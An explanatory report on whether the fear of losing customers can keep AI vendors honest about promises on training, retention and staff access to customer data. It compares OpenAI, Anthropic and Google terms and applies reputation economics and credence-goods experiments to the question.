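# Can reputation replace verification of AI vendors' promises about data and training?

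## What AI vendors promise about customer data and what customers can check

AI vendors sell the use of AI models, usually over the internet. A customer sends text or files to the vendor's computers, which run the model on them and send back a reply. Because customers don't control those computers, vendors publish promises about the data, for example that they will not train new models on it or let their staff read it. Customers can rarely check these promises, so in practice they rely on the expectation that a vendor caught breaking one would lose business. How well this threat can replace checking depends on what outsiders could see if a vendor broke a promise.

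Suppose a manufacturer pastes a confidential supply contract, including prices, into an AI service and gets back a good list of risky clauses. Six months later, the vendor breaks its own terms by training its next model on the contract. This doesn't change the manufacturer's bill or the list it already has, and the next model may even be slightly better at reading contracts. The manufacturer will notice nothing unless the model repeats the prices to someone who recognises them and speaks up. In this report, a violation means a vendor breaking its own promise, whether or not anyone finds out.

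### Five promises and the traces of breaking them

A promise not to train on customer data covers the manufacturer's contract. To break it, engineers would have to copy the contract into a training set, which would leave entries in the vendor's storage and job logs that employees who prepare training data could see. Outsiders have only the finished model, which might reproduce a distinctive passage if prompted in the right way. Vendors try to prevent this, with good reason. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) notes that Anthropic trains its models not to repeat personal data picked up by accident. The same safeguard would presumably hide some evidence of a violation. A repeated passage also proves little by itself, since the other party to the contract may have pasted it into a personal chatbot account whose settings allowed training.

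Retention promises limit how long the vendor keeps prompts and replies. The strictest is zero data retention (ZDR), a promise not to store them once the vendor has processed a request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives essentially this definition, with an exception for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which the company keeps for manual review and reporting. A violation would leave a copy on a disk or in a backup, where the vendor's engineers could find it. The customer would normally learn of the copy only if a theft or a court order exposed it.

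If a business misses a step in setting up zero data retention, Google stores its data without breaking any promise. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, the business must deal with caching that is on by default and can hold data for up to 24 hours. In one interface, it must also change a storage option that defaults to "true", and it must do without a Google Search feature that stores queries for up to three days.

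Limits on human access concern which employees may read customer material, and for what reasons. A violation leaves a log entry only if the vendor's tools write one, and the vendor holds the log. Anthropic shares part of its log with some business customers. Under its *Access Transparency*, an eligible organisation receives a record within two business days each time an employee views its content. The record contains the employee's department, a reason code and the message identifier, but no name. This lets a customer match a viewing to a particular request. However, Anthropic's own tools generate the records, so a customer who receives none must trust Anthropic that nobody bypassed those tools. The records also exclude consumer plans and the company's enterprise chat product. Workers may also provide evidence. King and colleagues cite reporters who interviewed contract workers reviewing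 chats for Meta. The workers said they routinely saw identifiable information, and the reporters identified at least one person from the chat data.

Customers also pay for a particular model, and a vendor could save money by secretly answering with a smaller or compressed one. Unlike secret training, this substitution changes what the customer receives, so a customer can look for it by sending the same test questions every week and comparing the replies. But replies vary from run to run, and vendors update their models for legitimate reasons, so a drop in quality may have an innocent explanation.

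Finally, vendors make statements about where their training data comes from. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* lists publicly available internet text, data from partnerships, and information that the company's researchers provide or generate. If a vendor trained on pirated books instead, it would harm the books' authors, who can prompt a model for their own text and recognize it. They can also sue, and a court may then order the vendor to disclose its datasets. The customer's stake is mostly legal. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* commits the company to defending paying customers against certain intellectual property claims, including claims about the data it used for training.

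### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google currently promise

All three vendors treat consumers and businesses differently, above all on training. According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, the company may train on conversations in personal accounts unless the user turns off "Improve the model for everyone". OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says the company does not train on data from business accounts or the API, the interface through which a customer's own software calls the model, unless the organisation opts in. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* allows training on consumer chats while the "Keep Activity" setting is on, but Google tells organisations that pay for its Workspace office software that it will not train on their prompts without permission. Anthropic's commercial terms state that the company "may not train models on Customer Content", though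 a business can waive this by joining the Development Partner Program described in Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*.

Anthropic's consumer terms are harder to summarise because its documents describe the default differently. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes training as something the user chooses to allow, but the underlying clause, which the terms-tracking site ConductAtlas reproduces, permits training "unless you opt out". Under Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), users must pick a setting to keep using the service, so both descriptions are partly accurate. King and colleagues count Anthropic as training by default, which seems the safer reading for a customer.

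| Service | Training | How long the vendor keeps chats | When staff may read them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, personal accounts | On unless the user turns it off | Saved chats: until the user deletes them. Temporary chats: up to 30 days | King and colleagues found terms that allow human review for training |
| OpenAI, business and API | Off unless the organisation opts in | Qualifying organisations choose, with ZDR available on the API | Under ZDR, never, apart from the flagged images |
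| Anthropic, personal accounts | On unless the user opts out | 30 days, or five years if the user allows training | Anthropic bars access by default, with exceptions for feedback and enforcement of its usage rules |
| Anthropic, business and API | Off unless the organisation opts in | API: up to 30 days as standard | Anthropic allows safety review and incident response |
| Google, personal Gemini accounts | On while "Keep Activity" is on | 18 months by default | Reviewers read a subset of chats |
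| Google, Gemini app in Workspace | Off without permission | Up to 36 months, as administrators decide | No human review for outside training without permission |

Even careful customers can miss the exceptions to these promises. If a ChatGPT user has opted out of training but clicks "thumbs up" on a reply, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation. Anthropic may use opted-out consumer chats that its safety systems have flagged, including to train models for its safeguards team. If a human reviewer has already handled a copy of a chat, Google keeps that copy for up to three years, even if the user deletes the chat.

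Business terms also have exceptions. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* allows it to keep flagged prompts and replies for up to two years and their safety scores for up to seven. Since June 9, 2026, under *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic has also required 30 days' retention for its most capable models, even for customers with zero data retention (ZDR). It softened this rule for eligible customers after a dispute. None of these practices is a violation, because the vendors disclose them. If an employee pastes the supply contract into a personal account, the business terms don't apply.

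### What the studies of privacy policies found

Few customers would piece all this together, but researchers at Stanford did. King and colleagues studied the six American developers that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They collected 28 documents by starting with each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025, following its links, and opening new accounts to find the documents the chatbot displayed. They coded the documents by hand, using categories drawn mainly from California's consumer privacy law, and a second team member reviewed each person's coding.

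King and colleagues found that all six developers appear to train on consumer chats by default. The evidence is weaker for Amazon, whose written policies do not mention AI training. The team relied on a notice inside the Nova chatbot, and their comparison table lists Amazon as "Not Specified". They also found that every developer seems to keep some chat data indefinitely, and that only Microsoft described removing specific identifying details, such as names and phone numbers, from chats before training. Developers typically left business customers' data out of training. King and colleagues call this a two-tiered system, in which paying organisations get a degree of privacy by default that consumers have to ask for and may not be able to get.

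Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, partly updates these findings. He examined the policies, help pages and settings screens of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek in February 2026, and again found that every provider trains on user data by default. Each provider also reserves the right to have people read conversations, but only Gemini warned users of this in the interface. Christakis says he did not audit how the companies handle data internally, and neither did the Stanford team. Both studies are therefore good evidence of what vendors promise, but not of how often they keep those promises.

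### Violations, data breaches and open revisions

Anthropic changed its consumer promise between the Stanford team's data collection and publication. Until September 2025 it trained on chats only if the user had explicitly opted in. It announced the new terms in August, showed existing users a pop-up, and gave them until October 8 to decide. This was an open revision, meaning a publicly announced change to a vendor's terms. Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025) called the change "quiet", and users may well have clicked past the pop-up, but anyone who looked could see the change. Anthropic may also update its commercial terms on 30 days' notice, though not retroactively.

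A data breach is access to data by an unauthorised outsider. A vendor can suffer one while keeping every promise in its terms, and it can break those promises without a breach, for example by secretly training on customers' contracts. A breach can also expose a broken promise, as when thieves publish chats that the vendor had promised to delete.

Open revisions are easy to count. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) extracted more than 3,000 sentence-level edits from the published policies of 11 providers. Many data breaches also become public. Nobody has a comparable count of violations, so how customers react to a breach or a revision is at best indirect evidence of how they would react to a violation.

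### An unusual credence good

Economists sort goods and services by when the buyer can judge their quality. Buyers can judge a search good, such as a desk, before paying, and an experience good, such as a restaurant meal, by using it. They cannot judge a credence good even after using it. An AI subscription combines all three. Customers can compare prices before subscribing and learn within days how useful the replies are, but even then they cannot tell whether the vendor is keeping its promise about data.

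Car repair is the usual example of a credence good. The mechanic both diagnoses the problem and does the work. The owner cannot tell whether the gearbox needed replacing, so the mechanic can sell too much work or too little, or bill for a part they never installed. A promise about data is different because the vendor does not diagnose anything. The manufacturer already knows that it wants nobody to train on its contract, and the only thing it doesn't know is whether the vendor complied.

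The other departure seems more serious. A badly repaired car may break down again, which gives the owner at least a hint. Secret training need not affect the service, so the buyer may never get such a hint. Even after ten years of excellent replies, a customer and the reviewers it might consult would know almost nothing about what the vendor did with their files. The promise to deliver a particular model is a partial exception, because customers may be able to detect a substitution from the replies.

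Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* states that the company "has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission", a claim that outsiders can do little to check. To confirm it, an outsider would need every dataset Anthropic has ever trained on, proof that the list was complete, and the permissions for each file. A single counterexample would refute it, but finding one would also require access to the training data or a leak from someone who has had access. The wording is also ambiguous. If an administrator switches on data sharing for a whole company, it is debatable whether a client whose contract appears in the prompts has given permission. The statement may be entirely true, but Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* could only report it as Anthropic's claim.

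Even a customer who could prove that a vendor broke its promise would have limited recourse under the standard contract. Anthropic's commercial terms require arbitration for most disputes, exclude lost profits, and generally cap damages at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. But refusing to use AI until vendors prove they keep their promises also has a drawback. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) remarked that believing vendors' promises not to train on customer data had become a huge competitive advantage.

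## When the fear of losing customers keeps a seller honest

If customers pay more because they believe a vendor's promises, the vendor has something to lose by breaking them. In the early 1980s economists worked out when this is enough to keep a seller honest. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, considered promises that no court will enforce, such as how a hamburger will taste. They assumed that managers care only about money, and that if a firm cheats one customer, every customer hears of it by the next purchase and never comes back.

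The threat of losing customers keeps a seller honest only if the price exceeds the cost by enough that the profits on future sales outweigh the one-time gain from cheating. In a perfectly competitive market, the price of a good hamburger just covers its cost. An honest firm earns nothing beyond its costs, so it loses nothing when its customers leave, and it may as well sell cheap meat at the full price once and close. Klein and Leffler compare the premium needed to prevent this to "protection money" that consumers pay to get what the firm promised.

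In the model, rivals can't compete the premium away, because customers know what a good hamburger costs to make and would realise that a cheaper seller had too little to lose by cheating. Rivals instead spend money on things that become worthless if they cheat, such as an expensive sign with the firm's name on it. This uses up the extra profit but keeps the incentive to be honest, since a firm that cheats never earns back what it spent.

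*Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (Shapiro, 1983) analysed the size of the premium. An earlier working paper, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (Shapiro, 1980), shows that the premium equals the interest rate times the cost a seller saves by cheating. Suppose a good product costs $100 to make and a shoddy one $60, and the interest rate is 10% per period. The good product must then sell for $104. A seller who passes off a shoddy one at that price makes $44 once. An honest seller makes $4 in every period, starting now, which is also worth $44 today. A newcomer has to sell good products at the shoddy price until customers trust it, and the $4 premium later repays that loss.

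Diners notice bad meat quickly, but Shapiro also considered attributes that buyers may miss even after the purchase, such as safety features. If buyers fail to see the true quality nine times out of ten, the premium in the example rises from $4 to $40. It rises less, to about $13, if buyers always find out but only after three periods. This is discouraging for promises about data, where the main problem is that customers may never find out.

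### The honesty condition

The same reasoning gives a condition for an AI vendor that could secretly break a promise. The trust rent, π, is the yearly profit the vendor earns only because customers trust it. Cheating adds a gain, g, each year, for example by saving the vendor the cost of licensed training data. The exposure probability, p, is the chance that the violation becomes known in a given year. After exposure, the vendor stops cheating. The exposure loss, λ, is the share of its trust rent that it then loses permanently.

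The last variable is the discount factor, δ, the value today of one dollar of profit next year. It is low for a vendor that cares little about future profit or may soon close. *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2024) calculates it by multiplying a seller's patience by its chance of surviving another period. A vendor that discounts next year's profit at 10% and has a 45% chance of closing within the year has a δ of 0.5.

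Now suppose the vendor is deciding whether to cheat for one more year. It gains g. If the violation surfaces, it loses λπ every year from next year on. A dollar a year starting next year is worth δ + δ² + δ³ + …, or δ/(1−δ), today, so exposure would cost the vendor δλπ/(1−δ). Multiplying by the chance of exposure gives the condition under which honesty pays:

g ≤ δpλπ/(1−δ)

The vendor faces the same choice every year, so if cheating for one year is unprofitable, cheating for ten is too. When p and λ both equal one, this is Klein and Leffler's condition. When only λ equals one, it matches Shapiro's rule for qualities that buyers may not notice.

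How likely exposure must be to keep a vendor honest depends heavily on how customers would react. Suppose a hypothetical vendor has a trust rent of $1 billion a year, would gain $100 million a year by cheating, and has a δ of 0.9, so permanently losing a dollar a year is equivalent to losing $9 today. If exposure would destroy all trust, the vendor risks $9 billion, and a probability of about 1.1% is enough to keep it honest. If exposure would cost it only 5% of the trust rent, it risks $450 million, and the probability has to be about 22%. If δ also falls to 0.5, it risks only $50 million, which is less than it gains from one year of cheating, so even certain exposure wouldn't keep it honest.

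| Share of trust rent lost after exposure (λ) | Lowest p that keeps the vendor honest, δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.8 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.1% | 2.5% | 10% |
| 20% | 5.6% | 12.5% | 50% |
| 5% | 22% | 50% | None is high enough |

Share-price studies give a rough idea of λ, but p is harder to estimate because nobody can count the violations that stay hidden.

The condition assumes a constant trust rent, but Klein and Leffler point out that a firm with growing demand needs a smaller premium because it has more to lose. If the trust rent and the gain from cheating both grow by 5% a year, the 22% in the table falls to about 12%. A vendor that also sells email or cloud storage may have even more to lose, if customers who learn of a violation drop those products too.

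Assuming that the loss is permanent probably makes reputation look stronger than it is. Jovanovic's *Product Recalls and Firm Reputation* models a firm whose price and value fall after a recall and then rise steadily until the next defect. Suppose an AI vendor lost its whole trust rent at first, but the shortfall then halved every year. It would risk about $1.6 billion instead of $9 billion, and the probability of exposure needed to keep it honest would rise from 1.1% to about 6%.

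Klein and Leffler also expected reputation to work badly when a dishonest seller can increase output at little cost. Their extreme example is money, which costs almost nothing to print. Secret training seems similar, since engineers who have built a way to copy some customers' files into a training set can add the rest with little extra work. But a vendor with more files to copy usually also has more customers to lose, so it isn't obvious whether the extra gain from cheating outweighs the extra potential loss.

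### One act of training and years of evidence

The argument so far assumes that a vendor is safe from detection once it stops cheating. This may be roughly right for a vendor that secretly answers with a cheaper model, because customers can no longer test last year's replies. But if a vendor trains on a manufacturer's supply contract, the evidence in storage logs, the finished model and engineers' memories may last for years after the vendor has benefited.

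Suppose the vendor does this once, and in every later year there is a chance p that the evidence surfaces, if it hasn't already. The chance that it first surfaces in year t is p(1−p)^(t−1), and a loss in that year counts for δ^t as much today. Adding up all future years gives the expected loss:

[λπ/(1−δ)] × [δp/(1−δ(1−p))]

The first bracket is the vendor's loss at the moment of exposure. The second reduces that loss because exposure may come late or never. With the same illustrative trust rent, an exposure loss of 5%, a yearly exposure probability of 5% and δ of 0.9, the brackets are $500 million and 0.31, so the expected loss is about $155 million. The vendor would train on the contracts only if doing so once were worth more than that. If the evidence lasted only a year, the expected loss would be $22.5 million.

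Lasting evidence can therefore make reputation a much better deterrent, but only for a patient vendor. An impatient vendor, with δ at 0.5, has an expected loss of about $5 million. Even at δ = 0.9, the expected loss drops to about $58 million if the vendor deletes the logs and retires the model after three years, leaving nothing to find.

The deterrent also weakens after the first violation. A vendor that has already trained on customer data may lose its reputation whatever it does next. A second violation adds to its expected loss only if it makes exposure more likely or more damaging.

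### What changes when the evidence is ambiguous

Customers rarely get clear proof, since even a model that repeats the prices in a confidential contract may have learned them legitimately. Suppose an honest vendor faces a yearly chance f of an accusation that is false but that customers believe, and that the accusation costs as much as a true one. Let p now be a cheating vendor's chance of a damaging accusation of either kind. Honesty then pays if

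g ≤ δ(p−f)λπ/(1−δ(1−f))

The difference between p and f now matters, because a vendor gains little by behaving well if it would lose its customers anyway. False accusations also reduce the future business that an honest vendor can expect to keep. In the example where exposure destroys all trust, a 5% yearly chance of a false accusation raises the p needed for honesty from 1.1% to about 6.6%. Customers could ignore weak evidence, but then they would also ignore some true accusations.

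Researchers who design online marketplaces face the same difficulty. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) notes that reputation systems usually assume feedback is tied to the truth. In the marketplaces it studies, where AI agents act as sellers, the platform receives only noisy and biased complaints.

Even a very patient seller can lose part of the value of its reputation when customers see only noisy signals of its honesty. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003) give an example in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* in which a seller earns 2 per period if it is honest and customers trust it, and 1 if it cheats and they don't. Customers see only a good or a bad signal. If honesty produces a good signal 80% of the time and cheating 40%, their formula caps the seller's average payoff at 1.5. The cap is below 2 because customers have to react to bad signals to keep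 the seller honest, and even an honest seller sometimes produces bad signals.

Customers' doubts about what kind of seller they face can lift a patient seller above this cap for a while. Some sellers might stay honest even when cheating would be more profitable, and an opportunist can profit by imitating them. But Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson proved in 2004 that the opportunist cannot keep up the imitation forever if customers see its conduct imperfectly. A single lapse would expose it if the evidence were clear, so it would have reason never to lapse. When the evidence is noisy, however, customers who have seen a long good record hardly change their minds after one bad signal. A small lapse then barely hurts the opportunist's reputation, so it keeps lapsing until the bad signals add up and customers work out what it is. A reputation can last longer if something, such as a change of management,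 gives customers new reasons to be unsure about the seller.

This result depends on customers receiving signals from which they could eventually identify the seller's conduct. Customers can keep testing a vendor's replies, so they could eventually detect that it had secretly substituted a cheaper model. They get so few signals about secret training that a vendor's good reputation could survive indefinitely, whether or not the vendor deserves it.

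### When a seller does the wrong thing to look honest

*Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) models a market in which a seller's concern to look good destroys all the gains from trade. *When is Reputation Bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2002) explains the model's example of a car mechanic. Each car is equally likely to need a new engine or a tune-up, and only the mechanic can tell which. He wants to do the right repair, but customers suspect that he may be a crook who replaces every engine. New customers can see which repairs he did before, but not whether the cars needed them.

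After an honest mechanic has replaced several engines in a row, replacing one more would convince customers that he is a crook. He is therefore tempted to do a useless tune-up even if the next car really needs an engine. Customers foresee this and stay away at that point. This means the previous engine replacement would already ruin him, so he is tempted to avoid that one as well. The same reasoning applies to each earlier replacement, back to the first.

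An AI vendor could face a milder version of this problem. A customer who learns from Anthropic's access records that an employee has viewed its content can hardly judge whether the viewing was necessary. If a few such records were enough to drive customers away, an honest vendor might skip an investigation of serious misuse. A complete collapse like the one in the mechanic's case seems unlikely here. Ely and Välimäki show that it can be avoided when all parties have long-run objectives, and business customers often stay with a vendor for years. Ely and colleagues add that it doesn't occur if customers initially consider it sufficiently likely that the seller is committed to honesty.

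### Why a known last period undoes the incentive

Suppose everyone knows that a vendor will close at the end of its fifth year. In that year it has no future sales to lose, so it will cheat however large the premium. Customers expect this and won't pay the premium that year. The vendor then has no trust rent to protect in the fourth year, so it will cheat then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Klein and Leffler, who set out this argument, note that it requires customers to know a date beyond which the firm will not operate. If they know only that it will close some day, the premium can still keep the vendor honest, and the risk of closure lowers δ.

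A seller's last period before closing is worse for an AI vendor's customers than for a restaurant's. Diners who know that a restaurant is about to cheat them can eat elsewhere. An AI vendor's customers can stop sending new files, but the vendor still holds whatever it has kept from earlier years. Retention limits reduce this risk. A vendor that deletes prompts after 30 days has about a month of material to misuse when it closes, while one that keeps them for five years may have everything its customers ever sent.

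A company's managers may also have less reason to protect its reputation if they expect to leave soon. An executive who plans to leave after the next model launch may care a good deal about the model's performance but less about a scandal four years later.

Klein and Leffler also assume that a firm caught cheating cannot return to the same industry under a new name. That seems reasonable for a large AI vendor with well-known products, but less so for small sellers of automated services. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) models when such sellers preserve or abandon their reputations if customers cannot reliably identify who is behind a service. A seller that can drop a bad name and start again can choose which period to treat as its last, and cheat its customers then.

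### Deterring violations and deterring their discovery

A vendor that fears losing customers can keep its promise or make a violation harder to find, and hiding the violation may be cheaper. The analysis so far leaves out this second option because it treats the
probability of exposure as something the vendor cannot change.

If exposure would destroy all trust and has a 5% chance of happening each year, cheating for a year brings in $100 million but carries an expected loss of $450 million, so the vendor stays honest. But suppose the vendor could cut that chance to 0.5% by spending $20 million a year to restrict who sees the training data, delete the logs early and pay departing engineers to keep quiet. The expected loss would fall to $45 million, while cheating would still bring in $80 million after the cost of concealment, so the vendor would cheat and hide it.

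When customers credibly threaten to leave, a vendor has a stronger reason to keep its promise, but hiding a violation also becomes worth more to it. If exposure would destroy all trust, each percentage point the vendor removes from p is worth $90 million per year of cheating, compared with $4.5 million if exposure would cost only 5% of the trust rent.

Pei analyses a seller that can erase its own record. An honest seller always supplies good products and never erases anything. An opportunist can supply a bad product and then erase the evidence for less than a good product would have cost, for example by paying an unhappy customer to delete a review. Buyers see only what remains, and they don't know how long the seller has been in business. A short clean record could therefore belong to an honest newcomer or to a long-established opportunist that has erased most of its history.

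The opportunist can keep its current standing by cheating and then erasing the record of it, so it will supply good products only if each addition to its record raises its future profits quickly. But if sellers tend to stay in business for a long time, many of those with short records are long-time cheats, so buyers need to see a long record before they trust anyone. Pei proves that when the seller is patient and long-lived enough, these two requirements conflict and the opportunist loses almost all the benefit of building a reputation. This holds even if buyers think the seller is probably honest.

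The result doesn't carry over directly to AI vendors, because their customers can easily find out how old the company is. In another respect, these customers are worse off than Pei's buyers, who see a record of good products that grows with each honest sale. An AI vendor that trains on nobody's contracts for a year adds nothing visible to its record, so that year looks the same as one in which it trained on them and successfully hid it.

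A vendor that never meant to cheat can also be tempted to conceal a mistake. Suppose a software bug copies customers' contracts into a training set, and an engineer finds out after the model is finished. If the vendor discloses the mistake and customers react as they would to any exposure, it loses $500 million in the example where exposure costs 5% of the trust rent. If it keeps quiet, its expected loss is the $155 million calculated earlier for a single act of training. On these numbers, the vendor loses less by disclosing only if customers punish a vendor that reports its own mistake less than a third as harshly as one whose mistake someone else uncovers.

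## What experiments found in markets where buyers cannot judge the service

In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), Darby and Karni introduced the term credence good and asked how much fraud survives when sellers face market pressure and care about their reputations. Economists have since studied this question in experiments with students in laboratories, undercover customers in garages and taxis and, more recently, AI models playing buyers and sellers. In these experiments, unlike in the market for AI services, the researchers usually know when a seller cheated even if the buyer doesn't.

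### Three ways to cheat and two remedies

*Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) uses a leaking car cooler to illustrate the three ways a mechanic can cheat. Economists call it undertreatment to replace only a gasket when the car needs a new cooler, overtreatment to fit a new cooler when a gasket would do, and overcharging to bill for a cooler after fitting a gasket.

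Dulleck and Kerschbamer worked out in 2006 when prices alone would keep a selfish mechanic honest. If customers are alike and commit to accepting the repair he recommends, either liability or verifiability is enough. Liability means the mechanic cannot do a cheap repair when the car needs an expensive one. Verifiability means the customer can see which repair the mechanic did, so he cannot bill for the other.

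In theory, verifiability keeps a seller honest through prices. Suppose a gasket costs the mechanic $20 to fit and a cooler $60. If he charges $60 for the gasket and $100 for the cooler, he earns $40 either way and has no reason to lie about what the car needs. Customers who understand this will avoid a mechanic whose prices make one repair more profitable than the other. Under liability, the two prices tend to converge, and the mechanic then does the cheapest repair that works.

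Verifiability in this sense doesn't let customers check whether they got the right repair. A driver who finds the old cooler in the boot knows that the mechanic replaced it, but not whether it needed replacing. Kerschbamer and Sutter (2017), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, describe verifiability as checking inputs and liability as checking outcomes. They add that even inputs can be hard to check, since the mechanic may show the driver a part from another car.

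Most of this research is about buyers who don't know what they need but can tell whether their problem has gone away. A separate literature deals with goods such as dolphin-friendly tuna, where buyers know what they want but cannot observe whether they got it. Promises about data are more like this second kind of good, so the results from repairs don't apply to them directly.

### An experiment with 936 students

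*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) tested the theory in groups of eight students, four as sellers and four as buyers, for 16 rounds. Each buyer was equally likely to need a cheap or an expensive treatment, and only the seller could tell which. The cheap one cost the seller 2 points and the expensive one 6. Buyers who traded always paid the price the seller charged, but received 10 points only if the treatment was sufficient. Anyone who didn't trade got 1.6 points.

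The researchers switched four features on or off, giving 16 versions of the market. With liability on, sellers could not choose an insufficient treatment. With verifiability on, they had to charge the price of the treatment they provided. With reputation on, buyers could recognise sellers they had met before, but learned nothing about how those sellers had treated others. With competition on, buyers saw all four sellers' prices and chose a seller. Without competition, the software paired buyers and sellers at random.

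In theory, trade should collapse when all four features are off, and either liability or verifiability should restore it completely. Reputation alone should change nothing, because everyone knew the game would end after round 16, which removes the incentive to be honest.

The table shows eight of the 16 versions. The undertreatment column covers buyers who needed the expensive treatment, and the overcharging column covers buyers who needed only the cheap one. The last column gives the gains from trade as a share of the maximum.

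| Features switched on | Buyers who traded | Undertreatment | Overcharging | Gains achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 53% | 88% | 18% |
| Liability | 82% | Impossible | 75% | 84% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 60% | Impossible | 16% |
| Liability and verifiability | 82% | Impossible | Impossible | 81% |
| Reputation | 63% | 56% | 62% | 27% |
| Competition | 73% | 73% | 79% | 13% |
| Reputation and competition | 85% | 64% | 62% | 14% |
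| Verifiability, reputation and competition | 93% | 36% | Impossible | 46% |

Liability had by far the largest effect. Sellers still overcharged most of the buyers they could, and prices rose, but buyers earned about twice as much per round as they did without any of the features. Verifiability alone had almost no effect. It works only if sellers post prices that make both treatments equally profitable, and they did so only about 4% of the time. Nearly all the other prices made the cheap treatment more profitable.

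Reputation brought in more buyers but didn't make sellers less likely to undertreat them. With reputation alone, buyers earned an average of 0.75 points per round, less than half what they would have received for staying out of the market. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that being able to recognise sellers may have made buyers too trusting. Competition lowered prices and increased trade but didn't reduce cheating overall.

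Reputation reduced overcharging even though buyers could never prove that a seller had overcharged them. But buyers could see which of the two prices they had paid, so a seller could perhaps win goodwill by sometimes charging the lower one.

Buyers punished the cheating they noticed. In the versions without liability, reputation or competition, they traded in 57% of the rounds that followed a sufficient treatment and only 32% of those that followed undertreatment. But a buyer who needed the cheap treatment could not detect that a seller would have undertreated someone else. In experiments by Huck, Lünser and Tyran, buyers always detected cheating, and reputation had a much larger effect than in the experiments by Dulleck and colleagues. Dulleck and colleagues suggest the difference in detection as one possible explanation.

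The design also made it hard for reputation to work, because without competition a buyer met any given seller only about four times and could not warn other buyers. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that reputation fails in general. Some sellers also didn't need a deterrent, since 27% provided an appropriate treatment in all 16 rounds with every feature off, although cheating would have earned them more.

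### Price competition and public records

In *Price competition and reputation in credence goods markets* (2013), Mimra, Rasch and Waibel let some buyers see how every seller had treated every buyer. Their main experiment had 256 participants and used the same costs and payoffs. All buyers could recognise sellers and choose among them. In half of the groups, sellers set their own prices. In the other half, the researchers fixed prices at 4 and 8 points for the first nine rounds, so an honest seller earned 2 points on either treatment.

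Fixed prices made sellers much more honest. During those nine rounds, sellers with fixed prices undertreated 31% of the buyers who needed the expensive treatment when buyers knew only their own history, and 24% when the records were public. When sellers competed by setting their own prices, the figures were 58% and 63%. Chance could not explain the difference between fixed and competitive prices, though it could easily explain the differences between private and public records.

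The reason seems to be that sellers who cheated could win buyers back by cutting prices. After undertreating someone for the first time, sellers who set their own prices cut the average price of the expensive treatment from 7.30 points to 6.04. Buyers often returned, although Klein and Leffler had assumed that customers would distrust a price too low to reward honesty. If customers of AI services do the same, a price war could shrink the trust rent and weaken the incentive to keep promises, even if customers still say they care about privacy.

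Public records of sellers' past conduct had mixed effects on overcharging. With competitive prices, overcharging rose from 78% to 87% when records became public, though the evidence for a real difference is weak. With fixed prices, it fell from 71% to 41%, but this gap disappeared when the researchers lowered both fixed prices by one point. Public records may therefore help only if honest sellers earn enough to make a good record worth having.

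Sellers also exploited their reputations near the end. Everyone in the fixed-price groups knew that from round 10 the higher price would drop to 3 points, which is less than the expensive treatment costs. Undertreatment then rose to 87%, as one would expect when honesty means a loss. But sellers had already started switching to undertreatment after round 8, while honest treatment was still profitable.

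### Garages and taxis

Students playing for 15 or 20 euros may behave differently from people with a business to protect. Schneider (2012) tested real mechanics by taking a car with known defects to garages. He told some that he lived nearby and wanted a garage he could keep using, and others that he was about to move away. More than half of the repairs were unnecessary, according to Balafoutas and Kerschbamer. Mimra and colleagues report that Schneider also found widespread undertreatment, and no evidence that the prospect of repeat business reduced either problem.

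This experiment tested whether mechanics fear losing one customer, and it provides less evidence about whether they fear a public scandal. Mechanics may also have thought that a regular customer would be no better than a one-time customer at spotting an unnecessary repair.

Taxi drivers in another field experiment responded much more strongly to reputation. Alysandratos, Georganas and Sutter (2022), in *Reputation vs Selection Effects in Markets With Informational Asymmetries*, asked whether markets with customer feedback might work better because feedback makes drivers behave or because honest drivers are more likely to join services that collect it. In 476 rides with four types of taxi, they found strong effects of reputation on prices and service quality, and practically no sign that more honest drivers had chosen such services. This suggests that feedback can improve the conduct of ordinary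 sellers, but passengers can judge much of a taxi ride for themselves, including the fare and the driver's manners.

An earlier experiment in Athens, which Kerschbamer and Sutter describe, tested how taxi drivers treat passengers who they think cannot judge the route or the fare. Three undercover passengers took the same route at almost the same time. One posed as a local, one as a Greek who didn't know the city, and one as a foreigner. In 348 rides, drivers took both kinds of stranger on longer detours than the locals. They overcharged 23% of the foreigners, who were unlikely to know the tariffs, and 6% of the Greeks. The drivers who cheated seem to have chosen passengers who wouldn't notice. An AI vendor could similarly take more care with customers who have the staff to investigate it, and those customers' good experiences would then be weak evidence of how it treats everyone else.

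### When someone else publishes the quality

Diners usually cannot see how clean a restaurant's kitchen is. In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a letter grade based on their hygiene inspections. Jin and Leslie (2003) compared the county with other parts of California and concluded that restaurants became cleaner, diners responded to the grades, and hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by 20%. For years, this study was a standard example of how publishing information about quality can make reputation work.

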